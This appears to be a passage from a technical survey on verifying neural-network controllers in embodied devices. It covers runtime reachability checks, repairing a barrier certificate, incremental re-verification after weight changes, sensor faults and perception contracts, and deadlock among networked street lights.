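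An alarm is useful only if something can respond to it. A fallback controller is a simpler controller that takes over when the monitor finds the learned one unproven or unsafe. It needs its own proof, which must cover the states in which it takes over. In the cold room with the window open, getting back to 18.5 °C in one step requires 2.9 degrees of heat, so no fallback can do it if the radiator can supply only 2.

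### Re-checking a robot while it drives

A device can repeat the proof during operation, using its current state and the obstacles it currently detects, instead of monitoring assumptions. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Case Study* on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons steered the robot through a left turn. The team trained the network on 100 demonstrations without obstacles, then placed obstacles of random size in the robot's path.

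Every 0.2 seconds, a reachability tool called POLAR-Express computed the set of positions the robot could reach under the network's control over the next ten steps. If that set overlapped an obstacle, a fallback controller steered the robot around it, and the network resumed control once its reachable set was clear. The robot got past single and multiple obstacles this way. At its top speed of 0.22 metres per second, it moved at most 4.4 centimetres between checks.

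Extending the check to look 15 steps ahead increased its running time to 0.26 seconds, which is longer than the interval between checks. With 30 steps, the fallback drove for 29.0 seconds of the trip instead of 21.0, partly because over-approximation builds up over a longer calculation and causes more false alarms.

The robot's safety in this study depends on a fallback that Yang and colleagues assumed was safe but did not verify. They note that the fallback could take the robot into states from which the network cannot recover. They ran the checks on a laptop and did not model errors in the robot's estimate of its position.

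Later designs deal with some of this. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. A 2025 architecture by Maderbacher and others lets the high-performance controller act only inside a region from which recovery is certified. Corsi and others (2024) use verification before installation to find the regions where online checks are needed, so that the device can skip them elsewhere.

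### When the new obstacle is there to stay

Repeated checks work well for temporary obstacles, such as a passing pedestrian. But if a shop installs a permanent display in a delivery robot's corridor, the fallback will intervene on every trip. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair the safety proof once instead of relying on repeated checks.

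Their starting point is a neural barrier certificate B. It is a barrier function with the sign reversed, so a run that starts at or below zero can never reach the unsafe states, where B is positive. A new obstacle breaks this argument because B may be negative where the obstacle now stands. The method draws a box around the obstacle, keeps the old controller and certificate outside it, and looks for new ones inside, in up to three stages:

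1. Keep the controller and change only the last layer of the certificate. The conditions are linear in those weights, so a linear program can solve them on a grid of states, with safety margins that cover the gaps between grid points.
2. If that fails, adjust the controller inside the box as well, using the remaining violation as the training error.
3. If that also fails, retrain both inside the box.

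A final check covers runs that enter or leave the box, because two certificates that are each valid in their own region may not be compatible at the border.

On four small control problems with five new obstacles each, the method restored the proof every time. Retraining everything exceeded its two-hour limit in most cases. Where retraining did finish, the repair was 17.3 times faster on average, but this covers only three cases, with speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5. The controllers lost 16.2% of their reward on average. On two of the problems, shrinking the box to 0.6 times its default scale made repair impossible, and enlarging it to 1.4 times made local retraining necessary.

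Lv and colleagues also compared the repair with shielding, in which a program checks each action and overrides unsafe ones. Over 200 runs of one problem with three obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times and used 573 seconds of computing, compared with 96 seconds for the repair. The shield succeeded in 97% of runs and the repair in 100%.

The first repair took between 50 seconds and more than 15 minutes, depending on the problem. A moving robot can't wait that long, so it still needs a fallback, or at least a safe way to stop, until the new proof is ready.

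### When the network itself changes

In the reference model for embodied agents, a device with a poor score goes back to "adjust" or "reconfigure". Either step can invalidate every proof about its network. Suppose "adjust" removes the street light's connection from the motion sensor to the first hidden neuron, changing its weight from 1.6 to 0. In the dark, with motion present and the receiver off, the lamp value falls from 0.447 to 0.315, so the lamp stays off and P1 fails. After "reconfigure", the specification may need rewriting too.

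Swapping the two hidden neurons, along with their connections, reorders the network's weights without changing its outputs. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) points out that model checking evaluates the function that a network computes, so such edits don't affect the result.

Editing a controller has also become easier. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes how the language model GPT-6 Astra edits a trained network's weights directly, which can adapt the network to a machine with a slower steering actuator without retraining. Training took 20 million simulated steps per network. A closed-loop proof for the old tractor would no longer apply, because both the network and the machine are different. If edits become quick, verification may become the slowest part of an update.

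Guarantees based on sampled runs also lapse. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains that changing a controller changes the distribution of its runs. The old runs therefore no longer represent how the device behaves.

#### Using the margin of the old proof

A small change to the last layer may need no new search. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that the old case splits still settle the property if the change is no larger than the old proof's margin divided by the largest possible size of the last hidden layer's output. (For requirements that combine several outputs, the formula also divides by the size of the coefficients.)

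For the street light, P1 holds if y is at most 0.405, which corresponds to a lamp value of 0.40. The linear bound proved that y is at most 0.347, which leaves a margin of 0.058. The hidden values are largest at p = 0 and r = 1, where they form the vector (0.250, 0.231), which has length 0.340. P1 therefore still holds after any change to the output weights with a length of up to 0.058/0.340 ≈ 0.17. If retraining changes only the output weight 1.7, raising it to 1.8, the change has length 0.1 and P1 remains proved.

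#### Reusing the case splits

For larger changes, the same team's tool, IVAN, reuses the structure of the old branch-and-bound search. The proof that more motion never lowers the street light's lamp value needed five bounds. Two were inconclusive, so the verifier split those boxes, which left three final boxes. After a slight change to the weights, a verifier can start with those three. If it can't prove the property on one of them, it splits only that one. IVAN also drops splits that barely helped the first time and favours those that worked well.

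The result is a full proof about the new network, because the tool recomputes every bound with the new weights. Only the speed depends on how similar the networks are. Ugare and colleagues report these speed-ups over starting afresh, where a value below 1 means that reuse was slower:

| Networks | Change to the weights | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | rounding to 16 bits | 9.5 |
| ACAS Xu | rounding to 8 bits | 3.1 |
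| Five image classifiers | rounding to 16 bits | 1.9 to 4.4 |
| Five image classifiers | rounding to 8 bits | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Five image classifiers | random changes of 2% | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Five image classifiers | random changes of 5% | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| Five image classifiers | random changes of 10% | 0.6 to 1.1 |

With 10% changes, reuse was slower on four of the five classifiers because the old splits no longer suited the new network. Reuse also requires the new network to have the same architecture as the old one, so it won't work after most "reconfigure" steps. A device that evolves its weights from scratch will probably gain nothing from reuse. The baseline verifiers date from 2023 or earlier, so the gain over today's tools may be smaller.

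*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that improves the order of checking by starting with the old cases that came closest to a violation. On 1,445 problems, Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when the new network violated the property and about as fast when the property held, so it suits updates that may well be faulty.

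If the network stays the same and the engineer only narrows an assumption, a finished proof still holds because it already covers the narrower range. Reusing work from the earlier check helps if that check timed out or found a counterexample that the new assumption excludes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to carry over the combinations of neuron states that the verifier has already ruled out. This cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds on 491 queries about certificates for a spacecraft-docking controller. These combinations depend on the exact weights, so a verifier has to discard them when the network changes.

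### Repairing a controller that fails

If the new check finds a real counterexample, the obvious response is to retrain the controller, but retraining can break something else. For example, the street light's lamp comes on in daylight when somebody passes. With the threshold at 0.40, changing both ambient-light weights from −0.8 to −2 fixes this. But at dusk, when there is motion and the receiver is off, the change lowers the lamp value from 0.427 to 0.389, so the lamp stays off and P2 fails.

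Only four of the 24 possible input combinations cause the daylight fault, so a safer repair is to override the lamp command for those four and leave the weights unchanged. The proofs of P1 and P2 still hold because those properties concern only darkness and dusk.

Kresse and colleagues apply a similar idea to closed loops, where the harmful decision may come well before the accident. A car may be approaching an obstacle so fast that braking no longer helps, and a repair must then change an earlier action. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each:

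1. It computes the reachable sets step by step until one of them leads to an unsafe state.
2. It searches for other actions that would keep the system safe.
3. If there are none, it goes back one step and looks for actions that stay safe for one step longer, repeating this as far as the start if necessary.
4. A solver chooses one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs found so far, preferring actions close to the original ones.
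5. It resumes the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Any controller the method returns is proved safe for the stated horizon, or for unlimited time if the reachable set stops growing. The method can also return "unknown". The repair is a small circuit that adds a correction only in the chosen cells.

The main test was a car following another car at constant speed. Some methods received the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, while others received only the rule that a crash is forbidden.

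| Method | Told which states are already lost? | Proved safe | Seconds | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning with the verifier BBReach | yes | yes | 25 | 96.9% |
| Fine-tuning with the verifier NCubeV | yes | yes | 1,760 | 47.8% |
| Local patch (REASSURE) | yes | could not be checked | 88 | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, braking as the only alternative | no | yes | 19 | 12.6% |
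| Fine-tuning with STLGym | no | no | 47 | 41.4% |

REASSURE changed the least, but it started from a different network that was already safer, and NCubeV doesn't support the patched network's architecture.

ReachECO did not reduce performance in the reported tests. The average reward of the five car controllers rose from 2,434 to 3,861. In a spacecraft-docking task, rewards stayed the same for two controllers and rose slightly for the third, where the repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The docking result is striking because CORA and JuliaReach left the docking problem unsolved in the 2026 competition, although that version used a conventional neural network. ReachECO's simpler controller may explain most of the difference, since the verifier does not have to bound a network.

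Still, reward measures only what the designers put into it. The repair changes the controller's actions only in the repaired cells, but a different action in one cell leads to different states later. A requirement about passenger comfort or travel time therefore needs a new closed-loop check, even after a tiny repair.

Some repairs may also be unnecessary. A third controller, for a simulated car, was safe in all 1,000 test runs but failed verification at step 3. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. Some of those cells almost never came up in the test runs, so the repair may have fixed a rare fault or only satisfied a loose bound. All three test problems had few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues say larger systems are the main remaining challenge.

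### Keep, re-run or withdraw

After any change, an engineer can work through these steps:

1. Compare the installed network, the model, the assumptions and the requirement with those in the proof. If nothing differs, or if the only differences are a narrower assumption and edits that leave the network's function unchanged, keep the proof.
2. If the surroundings have left the assumed range, withdraw the proof at once and switch to the fallback. If the change is temporary, reinstate the proof only when the assumption holds again and the device is back in a state that the proof covers. A room that has cooled to 17 °C is outside the heater's certified range even after somebody closes the window.
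3. If the change in the surroundings is permanent, widen the assumption and re-run the proof. If that fails and the change affects only a small part of the state space, try a local repair of the certificate.
4. If the network has changed, keep the old network installed until the new one passes. For a small change to the last layer, check the old proof's margin first. For other small changes with the same architecture, reuse the old splits, and otherwise start afresh. In a closed loop, try the old certificate before searching for a new one.
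5. If the new check finds a counterexample, repair the controller and re-run every property that the repair could affect. If it returns "unknown", don't install the new network on the strength of the old proof.
6. Replace any sampled guarantee with new runs whenever the controller or the conditions have changed.

A self-adapting street light has no engineer on hand to do this, but it can check P1 and P2 itself. Under assumption A, the two properties cover eight input combinations. The light's microcontroller can run new weights on all eight and reject the weights if the lamp stays off in any of them.

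## When sensors differ, fail or mislead

A street light can satisfy P1 and P2 in all eight input combinations and still stay off when somebody is there at night, because both properties concern what the motion sensor reports. If that sensor is stuck at 0, both properties are vacuously true. The readings l and m may not match conditions on the street, so a requirement that covers faulty sensors has to refer to the street itself: if somebody is within the motion sensor's range at night or dusk, the lamp is lit.

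A proof of this requirement holds only for particular sensor configurations. A device's sensor configuration is the set of sensors it has, with their placement, quality and working state.

### The street light with a broken sensor

The table shows the lowest lamp value while somebody walks past, over all combinations of p and r that assumption A allows. Based on the logs, the threshold between off and dim is 0.4018 or lower.

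| Fault | Dark street | Street at dusk | Is the passer-by always lit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.447 | 0.427 | yes |
| Light sensor stuck at 0 (night) | 0.447 | 0.447 | yes |
| Light sensor stuck at 1 (bright) | 0.4027 | 0.4027 | yes, barely |
| Motion sensor stuck at 0 | 0.343 | 0.315 | no |
| Motion sensor stuck at 1 | 0.447 | 0.427 | yes |
| Radio receives nothing | 0.447 | 0.427 | yes |

With the motion sensor stuck at 0 and the receiver off, every input is 0 on a dark street. Both weighted sums are 0 and both hidden values are 0.5, so y = 0.65, L ≈ 0.343 and the lamp stays off. When the receiver is on, the lamp value is 0.419 with no signal from the neighbouring light and 0.402 with a signal of 0.5, so the lamp is lit in both cases. A signal of 1 lowers the value to 0.383, and the lamp goes off. At dusk, the lamp stays off in every case.

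With the light sensor stuck at "bright", the worst case is again p = 0 and r = 0. Here z0 = 0.8 and z1 = 0.7, which gives h0 ≈ 0.310, h1 ≈ 0.332, y ≈ 0.394 and L ≈ 0.4027. The passer-by is lit by a margin of 0.0009, small enough that rounding in the printed weights could erase it. The result also depends on assumption A, because p = 0 and r = 0.5 would give 0.383.

Some faults waste energy instead. If the motion sensor is stuck at 1, the lamp never turns off, even at noon. If the light sensor is stuck at 0, a listening light that receives no signal stays on all day on an empty street.

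These results affect which value the program should substitute for a missing reading. If the motion sensor's wire breaks and the program passes 0, the network gets the same input as for an empty street. Passing 1 uses more electricity but keeps the street lit for passers-by. For the light sensor, the cautious value is 0. An engineer can set both defaults without changing the network's weights.

### Devices with different sensors

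Street lights that fit the reference model by Nascimento and colleagues can have different sensors, and therefore different network inputs. One might have a light sensor, a motion sensor and a radio, while another has only a light sensor. Removing an input neuron without changing the remaining weights has the same effect as holding its input at 0. A street light without a motion sensor therefore behaves like one whose motion sensor is stuck at 0, and fails the requirement in the same way.

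An earlier platform by Nascimento and colleagues lists a device's optional parts in a feature model. A designer can then discard the parts a product doesn't need, such as heart and EEG sensors on a street light. A device with n optional sensors has up to 2^n variants, so ten sensors give up to 1,024. Nascimento and colleagues also note that finding a suitable network for a chosen body is hard, so different variants may well have different networks.

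An engineer can verify such a family of devices in three ways:

- **Check each variant separately.** This gives the most precise answers, and it is the only option if each variant has its own network. It becomes impractical when there are many sensors, unless the manufacturer sells only a few of the possible combinations.
- **Add an input bit for each optional sensor.** The bit is 1 if the sensor is present and 0 if it is absent, and the verifier treats it as unknown. One query then covers every variant, and a counterexample shows which variant fails. The verifier may still have to split on every bit, but a single bound can often settle many variants together. A network trained with these bits can also learn to distinguish "no sensor" from "nobody there".
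- **Let the doubtful input take any value.** If the requirement holds for every possible reading, it holds whether the sensor is clean, dirty, stuck or missing.

The worst-case approach works for the street light's light sensor. With m = 1, the lamp value falls as l rises, so l = 1 is the worst light reading. The lamp value there is 0.4027, which proves that motion lights the lamp whatever the light sensor reads. The approach fails for the motion sensor, because some readings leave the passer-by unlit. If a device depends on a sensor in this way, the engineer has to require that sensor or change the design.

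### Bounded errors and late readings

Most sensors are slightly wrong most of the time. The usual model of a reading is x + e, where x is the true value and e is any error up to a stated limit.

Take the room heater again, with 10 °C outside and a permitted range of 18.5 to 21.5 °C. If its thermometer is off by e, the next temperature is

20 + 0.4(x − 20) − 0.5e.

An error in the reading therefore shifts the next temperature by half the error, or by less if the reading is above 22 °C, because the radiator is then off. The heater's certificate holds for shifts of up to 0.9 degrees per step, so the thermometer can be off by up to 1.8 degrees, in either direction and by a different amount each time. Other disturbances count towards the same 0.9 degrees. If a draught cools the room by 0.5 degrees per step, the thermometer can shift the temperature by only 0.4 degrees, so its reading can be off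 by at most 0.8 degrees.

A stuck sensor's error has no such fixed limit. Suppose the thermometer freezes at 20 °C while the room really is at 20 °C. The room stays at that temperature at first, because the radiator supplies exactly the heat the room loses. If the temperature outside then drops to 5 °C, the room cools to 18.3 °C within 40 minutes. The earlier proof covered outside temperatures from 1 to 19 °C, but only with a working thermometer.

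Delayed readings require a different model, because the next temperature depends on older temperatures as well as the current one. The verifier has to store those older temperatures as extra state variables. In the heater, readings that are 20 minutes old make the temperature swing above and below 20 °C, but the swings die out. With readings 30 minutes old, the swings slowly grow until the room's temperature leaves its range, even if every reading was accurate when the thermometer took it.

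### Working backwards from failure

A verifier can also work backward from the forbidden states to find every state from which sensor errors could lead to them. Suppose the heater's thermometer can be off by 2 degrees. A room is certain to stay in range for one step only if it starts between 18.75 and 21.25 °C, and for two steps only if it starts between 19.375 and 20.625 °C. No starting temperature guarantees this for three steps. For example, if the thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high, a room that starts at 20 °C cools to 19, 18.6 and then 18.44 °C over three steps.

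Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this for continuous motion. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, applied it to controllers with imperfect sensing. The standard method assumes that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues keep the controller fixed and treat the sensing error as an opponent, so the system moves according to

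ẋ = f(x, π(x + e), d),

where π is the controller, e the error in the estimated state and d any other disturbance. Let c(x) be the clearance, which is positive in safe states and zero or negative in failure states. W(x, t) is the smallest clearance that the system reaches between time t and the horizon T if e and d do as much harm as possible. A start is safe if W is positive. W solves

min{∂W/∂t + H, c(x) − W} = 0, with W(x, T) = c(x),

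H = min over d and e of ∇W · f(x, π(x + e), d).

H is the rate of change of W under the most harmful error and disturbance. A solver starts at time T, where W equals the clearance, and works backwards on a grid of states. The term c(x) − W keeps W from exceeding the current clearance.

The most harmful error is hard to find because a neural network can respond to errors in complicated ways. Lin and colleagues calculate this error exactly for a simple control rule. For a network, they use alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the commands that the network could give for any permitted estimate, so the result is sound but may be too cautious.

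Their first test was an aircraft that uses a wing camera to stay within 10 metres of a runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from each image, and a simple formula steers. The team measured the network's errors on simulated images and set limits that covered a chosen share of them. The aircraft's starting state was safe for 20 seconds with limits covering 99.68% of the errors, but not with limits covering 99.7%, so the few errors in between are evidently large enough to change the result. The proof doesn't apply if one of the excluded errors occurs.

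The second test used a rover whose position error grows by 0.1 metres per second while its headlights are off. Lin and colleagues compared their results for a non-neural controller with 10,000 random simulations from each grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states, probably because random errors tend to cancel out, while the dangerous ones stay in the same direction. The analysis also showed how long the rover could safely drive in the dark before switching its lights on.

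On a simpler rover problem, the verifier NNV 2.0 marked a region 1.9 to 3.2 times larger than the new method did as potentially unsafe. NNV 2.0 took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the new method took about 27 seconds on a GPU. The new method may lose this advantage on systems with more state variables, because a grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six.

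Lin and colleagues point out that a large enough error limit can cover any sensing error. But for a frozen reading or an obstacle that the camera misses, the limit may have to span the sensor's whole range, and it may then be impossible to prove anything useful about the controller.

### When the input is a whole scene

A thermometer reading depends mainly on the temperature, but a camera image of the car ahead depends on the car's distance and colour, the weather and everything else in view. Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a car five metres away, so a verifier needs some model of what the sensor would produce.

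#### Lidar and geometry

Lidar measures distances with laser beams, which makes it easier to model than a camera. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) gave an early way to verify a lidar-guided robot moving among obstacles with straight edges. It divides the floor into regions within which each beam always hits the same edge. Within a region, every reading is a linear function of the robot's position. For example, a beam pointing straight at a wall 5 metres along the x-axis gives a reading of 5 − x. A solver can therefore check which regions the network could steer the robot into next. Working back from the obstacles gives a set of safe starting positions.

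With 12 obstacle corners and 298 beams, dividing the floor into 142,487 regions took 87 seconds. Analysing the network was much slower. Finding the possible on/off patterns in a single region took 3.5 hours for a network with only 62 neurons in three layers. The method also assumes that the robot never turns its scanner, that the map is complete and that every beam returns the correct distance. Sun and colleagues left lidar errors to future work.

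In *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*, Ivanov and colleagues (2019) found that lidar errors caused a small racing car to crash. When a surface reflected a beam away, the lidar reported open space in that direction. As *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) recounts, the team had verified the controllers in a simulated environment, and covering the reflective surfaces greatly reduced accidents. About 10% of runs were still unsafe with the surfaces covered. In simulation, removing five beams near the turn reproduced much of the real car's behaviour, but the team could not train a network to withstand such faults with the algorithms they used. A delivery robot could have the same problem near a polished metal door.

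#### Learned image models

For controllers that use cameras, researchers often train a second network to generate the images. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) used a generator that takes the true state and a few random numbers, called latent variables, which represent everything else that might change the image. Connecting the generator to the controller gives one larger network, with the same inputs as the generator, that ordinary verifiers can handle.

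Their braking car has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The team divided distance and speed into 10,000 cells and rounded each computed set outwards to whole cells. When they rounded after every control step, they couldn't prove any cell safe, because even a distant, almost stationary car seemed to move one cell closer at each step until it crashed. They proved 384 cells safe by joining two steps into one calculation, and 2,669 by joining three. Halving the control rate to 10 decisions per second left far fewer cells undecided but made slightly more cells unsafe, so changing a device to make its proof easier can also make the device worse.

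In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) settled all 10,000 cells, including those their earlier tool, CLIPPER, had left undecided. They proved 6,536 safe and found violations in the other 3,464, using 1,043 GPU-hours. They obtained more than half of the proofs by working backwards from the collision.

They also built a smaller image model for a colour version of the problem. Its latent variables represent physical conditions such as lighting, so the proof covers a range of conditions that an engineer can name. With this model, they settled over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. However, they replaced the part of the controller that estimates distance with a simpler network. Its average error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the original, but in about ten GPU-hours the verifier could prove 120 cells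 instead of 10.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, go further and remove the latent variables. They argue that these variables have no physical meaning and force the verifier to consider images the camera would never produce. Their model generates one image per state and concentrates on the pixels that affect the controller. This narrowed the computed ranges for how well the system met its requirement by a factor of 1.9 to 69.

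Part of that gain comes from leaving out real variation. On a street, a car at a given distance produces different images at noon and in the rain, and a model with one image per state covers only one of them. Such a model may be good enough for a warehouse robot under constant lighting, but latent variables with a physical meaning are the better choice for outdoor devices.

The proof concerns generated images, whichever model the engineer chooses. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the image model doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. Akinwande and colleagues tested their model on images it hadn't seen, but those also came from a simulator, and no theorem connects the model to a real camera.

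#### Contracts on perception error

A perception contract avoids modelling the images. It states how wrong the perception system's estimates may be in each true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function M that gives a set of permitted estimates for each true state x in a safe region R. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state in R and every environment covered, the actual estimate belongs to M(x).
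- **Correctness:** if the estimate belongs to M(x), the controller keeps the system in R.

For the heater, M(x) could be every reading from x − 1.8 to x + 1.8. The calculation above proves correctness. Conformance depends on the thermometer and must be checked by measurement. Separating the two is useful because the correctness proof still holds when a camera or image network is replaced, so only conformance needs checking again.

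Conformance is also the weak point, since engineers can usually check it only on data. Miao and colleagues simulated a car following another in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 were safe with perfect sensing, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with real image networks. The team then trained a network to estimate which true states could have produced each observation, and had the controller respond to the most dangerous one. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe cases safe and increased journey times by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state fell outside the estimated set at some point, so the safety theorem no longer applied. On separate test data, the estimated set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

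A contract can also be limited to the conditions in which perception works. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that narrows a contract using both data and the safety requirement. For an aircraft landing by camera, the algorithm can identify conditions that may make the landing unsafe, such as a low sun. Knowing these conditions is more useful than knowing an average error rate, because an operator can avoid them.

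### Choosing which faults to cover

No proof can cover every possible fault, so the engineer needs a list of faults for the proof to cover. A good starting point is what number the network receives when each sensor is unplugged, frozen, dirty, late or badly mounted. The list should also include conditions that mislead a healthy sensor, such as low sun, fog and reflective surfaces. Maintenance records and crashes in simulation will add others.

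For a small network, a program can check every single sensor fault and every pair of faults. The street light's light input can be stuck at any of 3 values, its motion input at 2 and its radio input at 3, which gives 8 single faults and 21 pairs. Checking them all takes well under a second. In a larger device, the pairs most worth checking are those with a common cause, such as a shared power supply. For example, if one failure leaves the street light's light sensor at 1 and its motion sensor at 0, the street light never comes on.

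Each fault on the list then needs a response. The engineer can prove that the device tolerates it, as with the stuck light sensor, or add a monitor and a safe default. For example, a motion sensor that detects nobody all day on a busy street is probably broken, so the program can replace its reading with 1. If neither is possible, the fault belongs in the written assumptions, where the people who maintain the device will see it.

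### Recognising a proof that assumes perfect sensing

Akinwande and colleagues observe that research on verifying these control loops has mostly considered controllers that see the exact state. Such proofs often don't state this as an assumption, but there are signs to look for:

- The same symbol stands for the true state and the network's input, as in u(x_t) in the general model of the loop. A disturbance elsewhere in the formula doesn't fix this if it changes only how the system moves.
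- The requirement mentions readings instead of the world, as P1 does with "m = 1".
- The assumptions give no limits for sensor error or delay, and don't cover missing readings.
- For cameras, every image used to build and test the model came from the same simulator.

A direct check is to replace the network's input x with x + e, where e is the sensor error, and rerun the proof with increasing limits on e. If the proof fails at the smallest limit, the original depended on perfect sensing. For the heater, the proof holds for errors up to 1.8 degrees, which an installer can compare with the thermometer's data sheet.

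## When devices act on one another

Nascimento and Lucena's published logs suggest that neighbouring street lights can help when a lamp fails at night. A light sends 0.5 when it is dark, its receiver is off, and there is no motion or signal. A listening light that receives 0.5 in the dark comes on dim. Both rules hold for each light on its own, but a light with a failed lamp may still get no help.

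The light that sends 0.5 also stays unlit and leaves its receiver off for the next cycle. If every light on the street starts like this and nobody passes, each receiver is still off in the next cycle. Each program therefore sets the received signal to 0, and each network gets the same four inputs and gives the same three outputs. All the lights keep sending and none of them receives, a joint state called a deadlock because the devices cannot leave it by themselves.

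Nascimento and Lucena attribute the 0.5 signal to lights with broken lamps, because in their logs only those lights sent it. But the network has no input for a broken lamp, so a working light with the same readings also sends 0.5.

A power cut at night could cause the deadlock. If the program declares the listening decision as an ordinary global variable, C++ sets it to 0 when the device restarts. Daylight might also cause it. With the printed weights, a listening light in daylight without motion has a listening value of 0.641. This is between the logged values for "listen" and "do not listen", so we can't tell from the log whether the receivers switch off in the morning. If they do, they stay off into the night until somebody passes.

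Keeping an empty street dark saves energy and isn't a fault in itself. When a person walks up to a working light, they set off its motion sensor and the light turns on, as P1 requires. If the light has failed, it stays dark and the neighbouring lights can't receive its signal.

The obvious repair is to force every receiver on in, say, every tenth cycle. The light then receives its neighbours' signals, comes on dim and keeps its receiver on. But in the dark, a light with its receiver on comes on dim even when no signal arrives, so the whole street may now stay dimly lit when nobody is there. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, because the specification for a single light doesn't cover it.

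### How quickly the joint states multiply

Manganaris and colleagues note that reachability analysis can check that a program with several parts never deadlocks. For street lights, this means examining the lights together, which takes much more computation as the number of lights grows.

Under assumption A, one light has 24 possible input combinations. Three lights, as in the physical test, have up to 24³ = 13,824 joint combinations, which a laptop can check in well under a second. The 18 simulated lights have up to 24¹⁸, or about 7 × 10²⁴. At a billion combinations per second, checking them all would take more than 200 million years.

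A good model needs fewer joint states, because a received signal has to come from a neighbour, which rules out many combinations. If the lamps don't affect the sensors, only each light's listening decision (two values) and the signal it sent (three values) carry over to the next cycle. That leaves at most 6¹⁸, or about 10¹⁴, joint states. Model checkers can also handle large groups of states at once instead of listing them, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of lights.

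Real radio networks add to the count:

- **Lost messages.** The model has to allow a received signal of 0 whenever a neighbour has sent something else.
- **Late messages.** If a signal can arrive up to two cycles late, the model has to remember each light's last two signals. This multiplies the number of joint states by up to 9¹⁸, or about 10¹⁷.
- **Separate clocks.** In the simulator all the lights act at once. On separate clocks, any group of them may act before the rest, so a single step for 18 lights can happen in 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 ways.
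- **Devices that join or leave.** A replacement light may start with its receiver off while its neighbours are listening, and a removed light leaves its neighbours with one fewer source of signals.

Nascimento and Lucena saw no significant effect from the separate clocks of their three prototypes, but they point out that the test was small and controlled. The deadlock doesn't depend on timing, because a light with its receiver off repeats the same step whatever the others do. The street stays stuck no matter what order the lights act in.

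### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids the joint model by checking one device at a time against a stated assumption about its neighbour. For two devices, 1 and 2, and a requirement on device 1, it works like this:

1. Choose an assumption about how device 2 behaves.
2. Check that device 1 meets the requirement whenever device 2 behaves as assumed. If it doesn't, find out whether device 2 can really produce the behaviour in the counterexample. If it can, the fault is real. Otherwise, tighten the assumption to exclude that behaviour and repeat the check.
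3. Check that device 2 always behaves as assumed. If it doesn't, find out whether the offending behaviour makes device 1 fail. If it does, the fault is real. Otherwise, loosen the assumption and go back to step 2.

If both checks pass, the pair meets the requirement. The loop may not end when the devices have infinitely many states.

Take two of the heated rooms from earlier, side by side, and suppose that three tenths of the temperature difference between them passes through the wall in each step. Each room has to stay between 18.5 and 21.5 °C. With x for room 1 and y for room 2, the next temperature of room 1 is

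20 + 0.4(x − 20) + 0.3(y − x).

An engineer might first assume that room 2 stays between 15 and 25 °C. The check fails, because with x = 21.5 and y = 25 room 1 reaches 21.65 °C. Room 2 has the same heater and shouldn't get that warm, so the engineer tightens the assumption to 18.5 to 21.5 °C. The two rooms then differ by at most 3 degrees, so the wall shifts room 1 by at most 0.9 degrees, which is the limit in the heater's certificate.

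The proof for room 1 assumes that room 2 stays in range, and the proof for room 2 assumes the same of room 1. This circularity is valid because each proof only has to show that if both rooms are in range at step t, its own room is in range at step t + 1. Both rooms start in range, so by induction both stay in range.

A circular argument cannot prove that two rooms are in range if each room's condition at step t depends on the other's at the same step. "Room 1 is in range at step t if room 2 is in range at step t" and its converse are both true when both rooms are out of range at 10 °C. The same problem arises with conditions about what eventually happens. Suppose each of two street lights will eventually switch its receiver on if the other eventually does. Two lights that never switch their receivers on satisfy both conditions. To prove that the receivers are eventually switched on, an engineer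 needs an argument that isn't circular, for example one showing that one light switches its receiver on without waiting for the other.

The method extends well to long rows of devices because the argument depends on how many neighbours each room has, not on the total number of rooms. In a corridor, each room has at most two neighbours, so the same bound works for 3 rooms or 300 if each wall passes no more than 0.15 of the difference per step.

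### Model checking several neural agents

A joint model is the natural choice when a requirement can't easily be divided between devices. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues study agents that perceive through neural networks and choose actions with ordinary programs. They use a bounded form of alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents can bring about. For instance, one could ask whether two lights can keep the pavement between them lit whatever a third light does.

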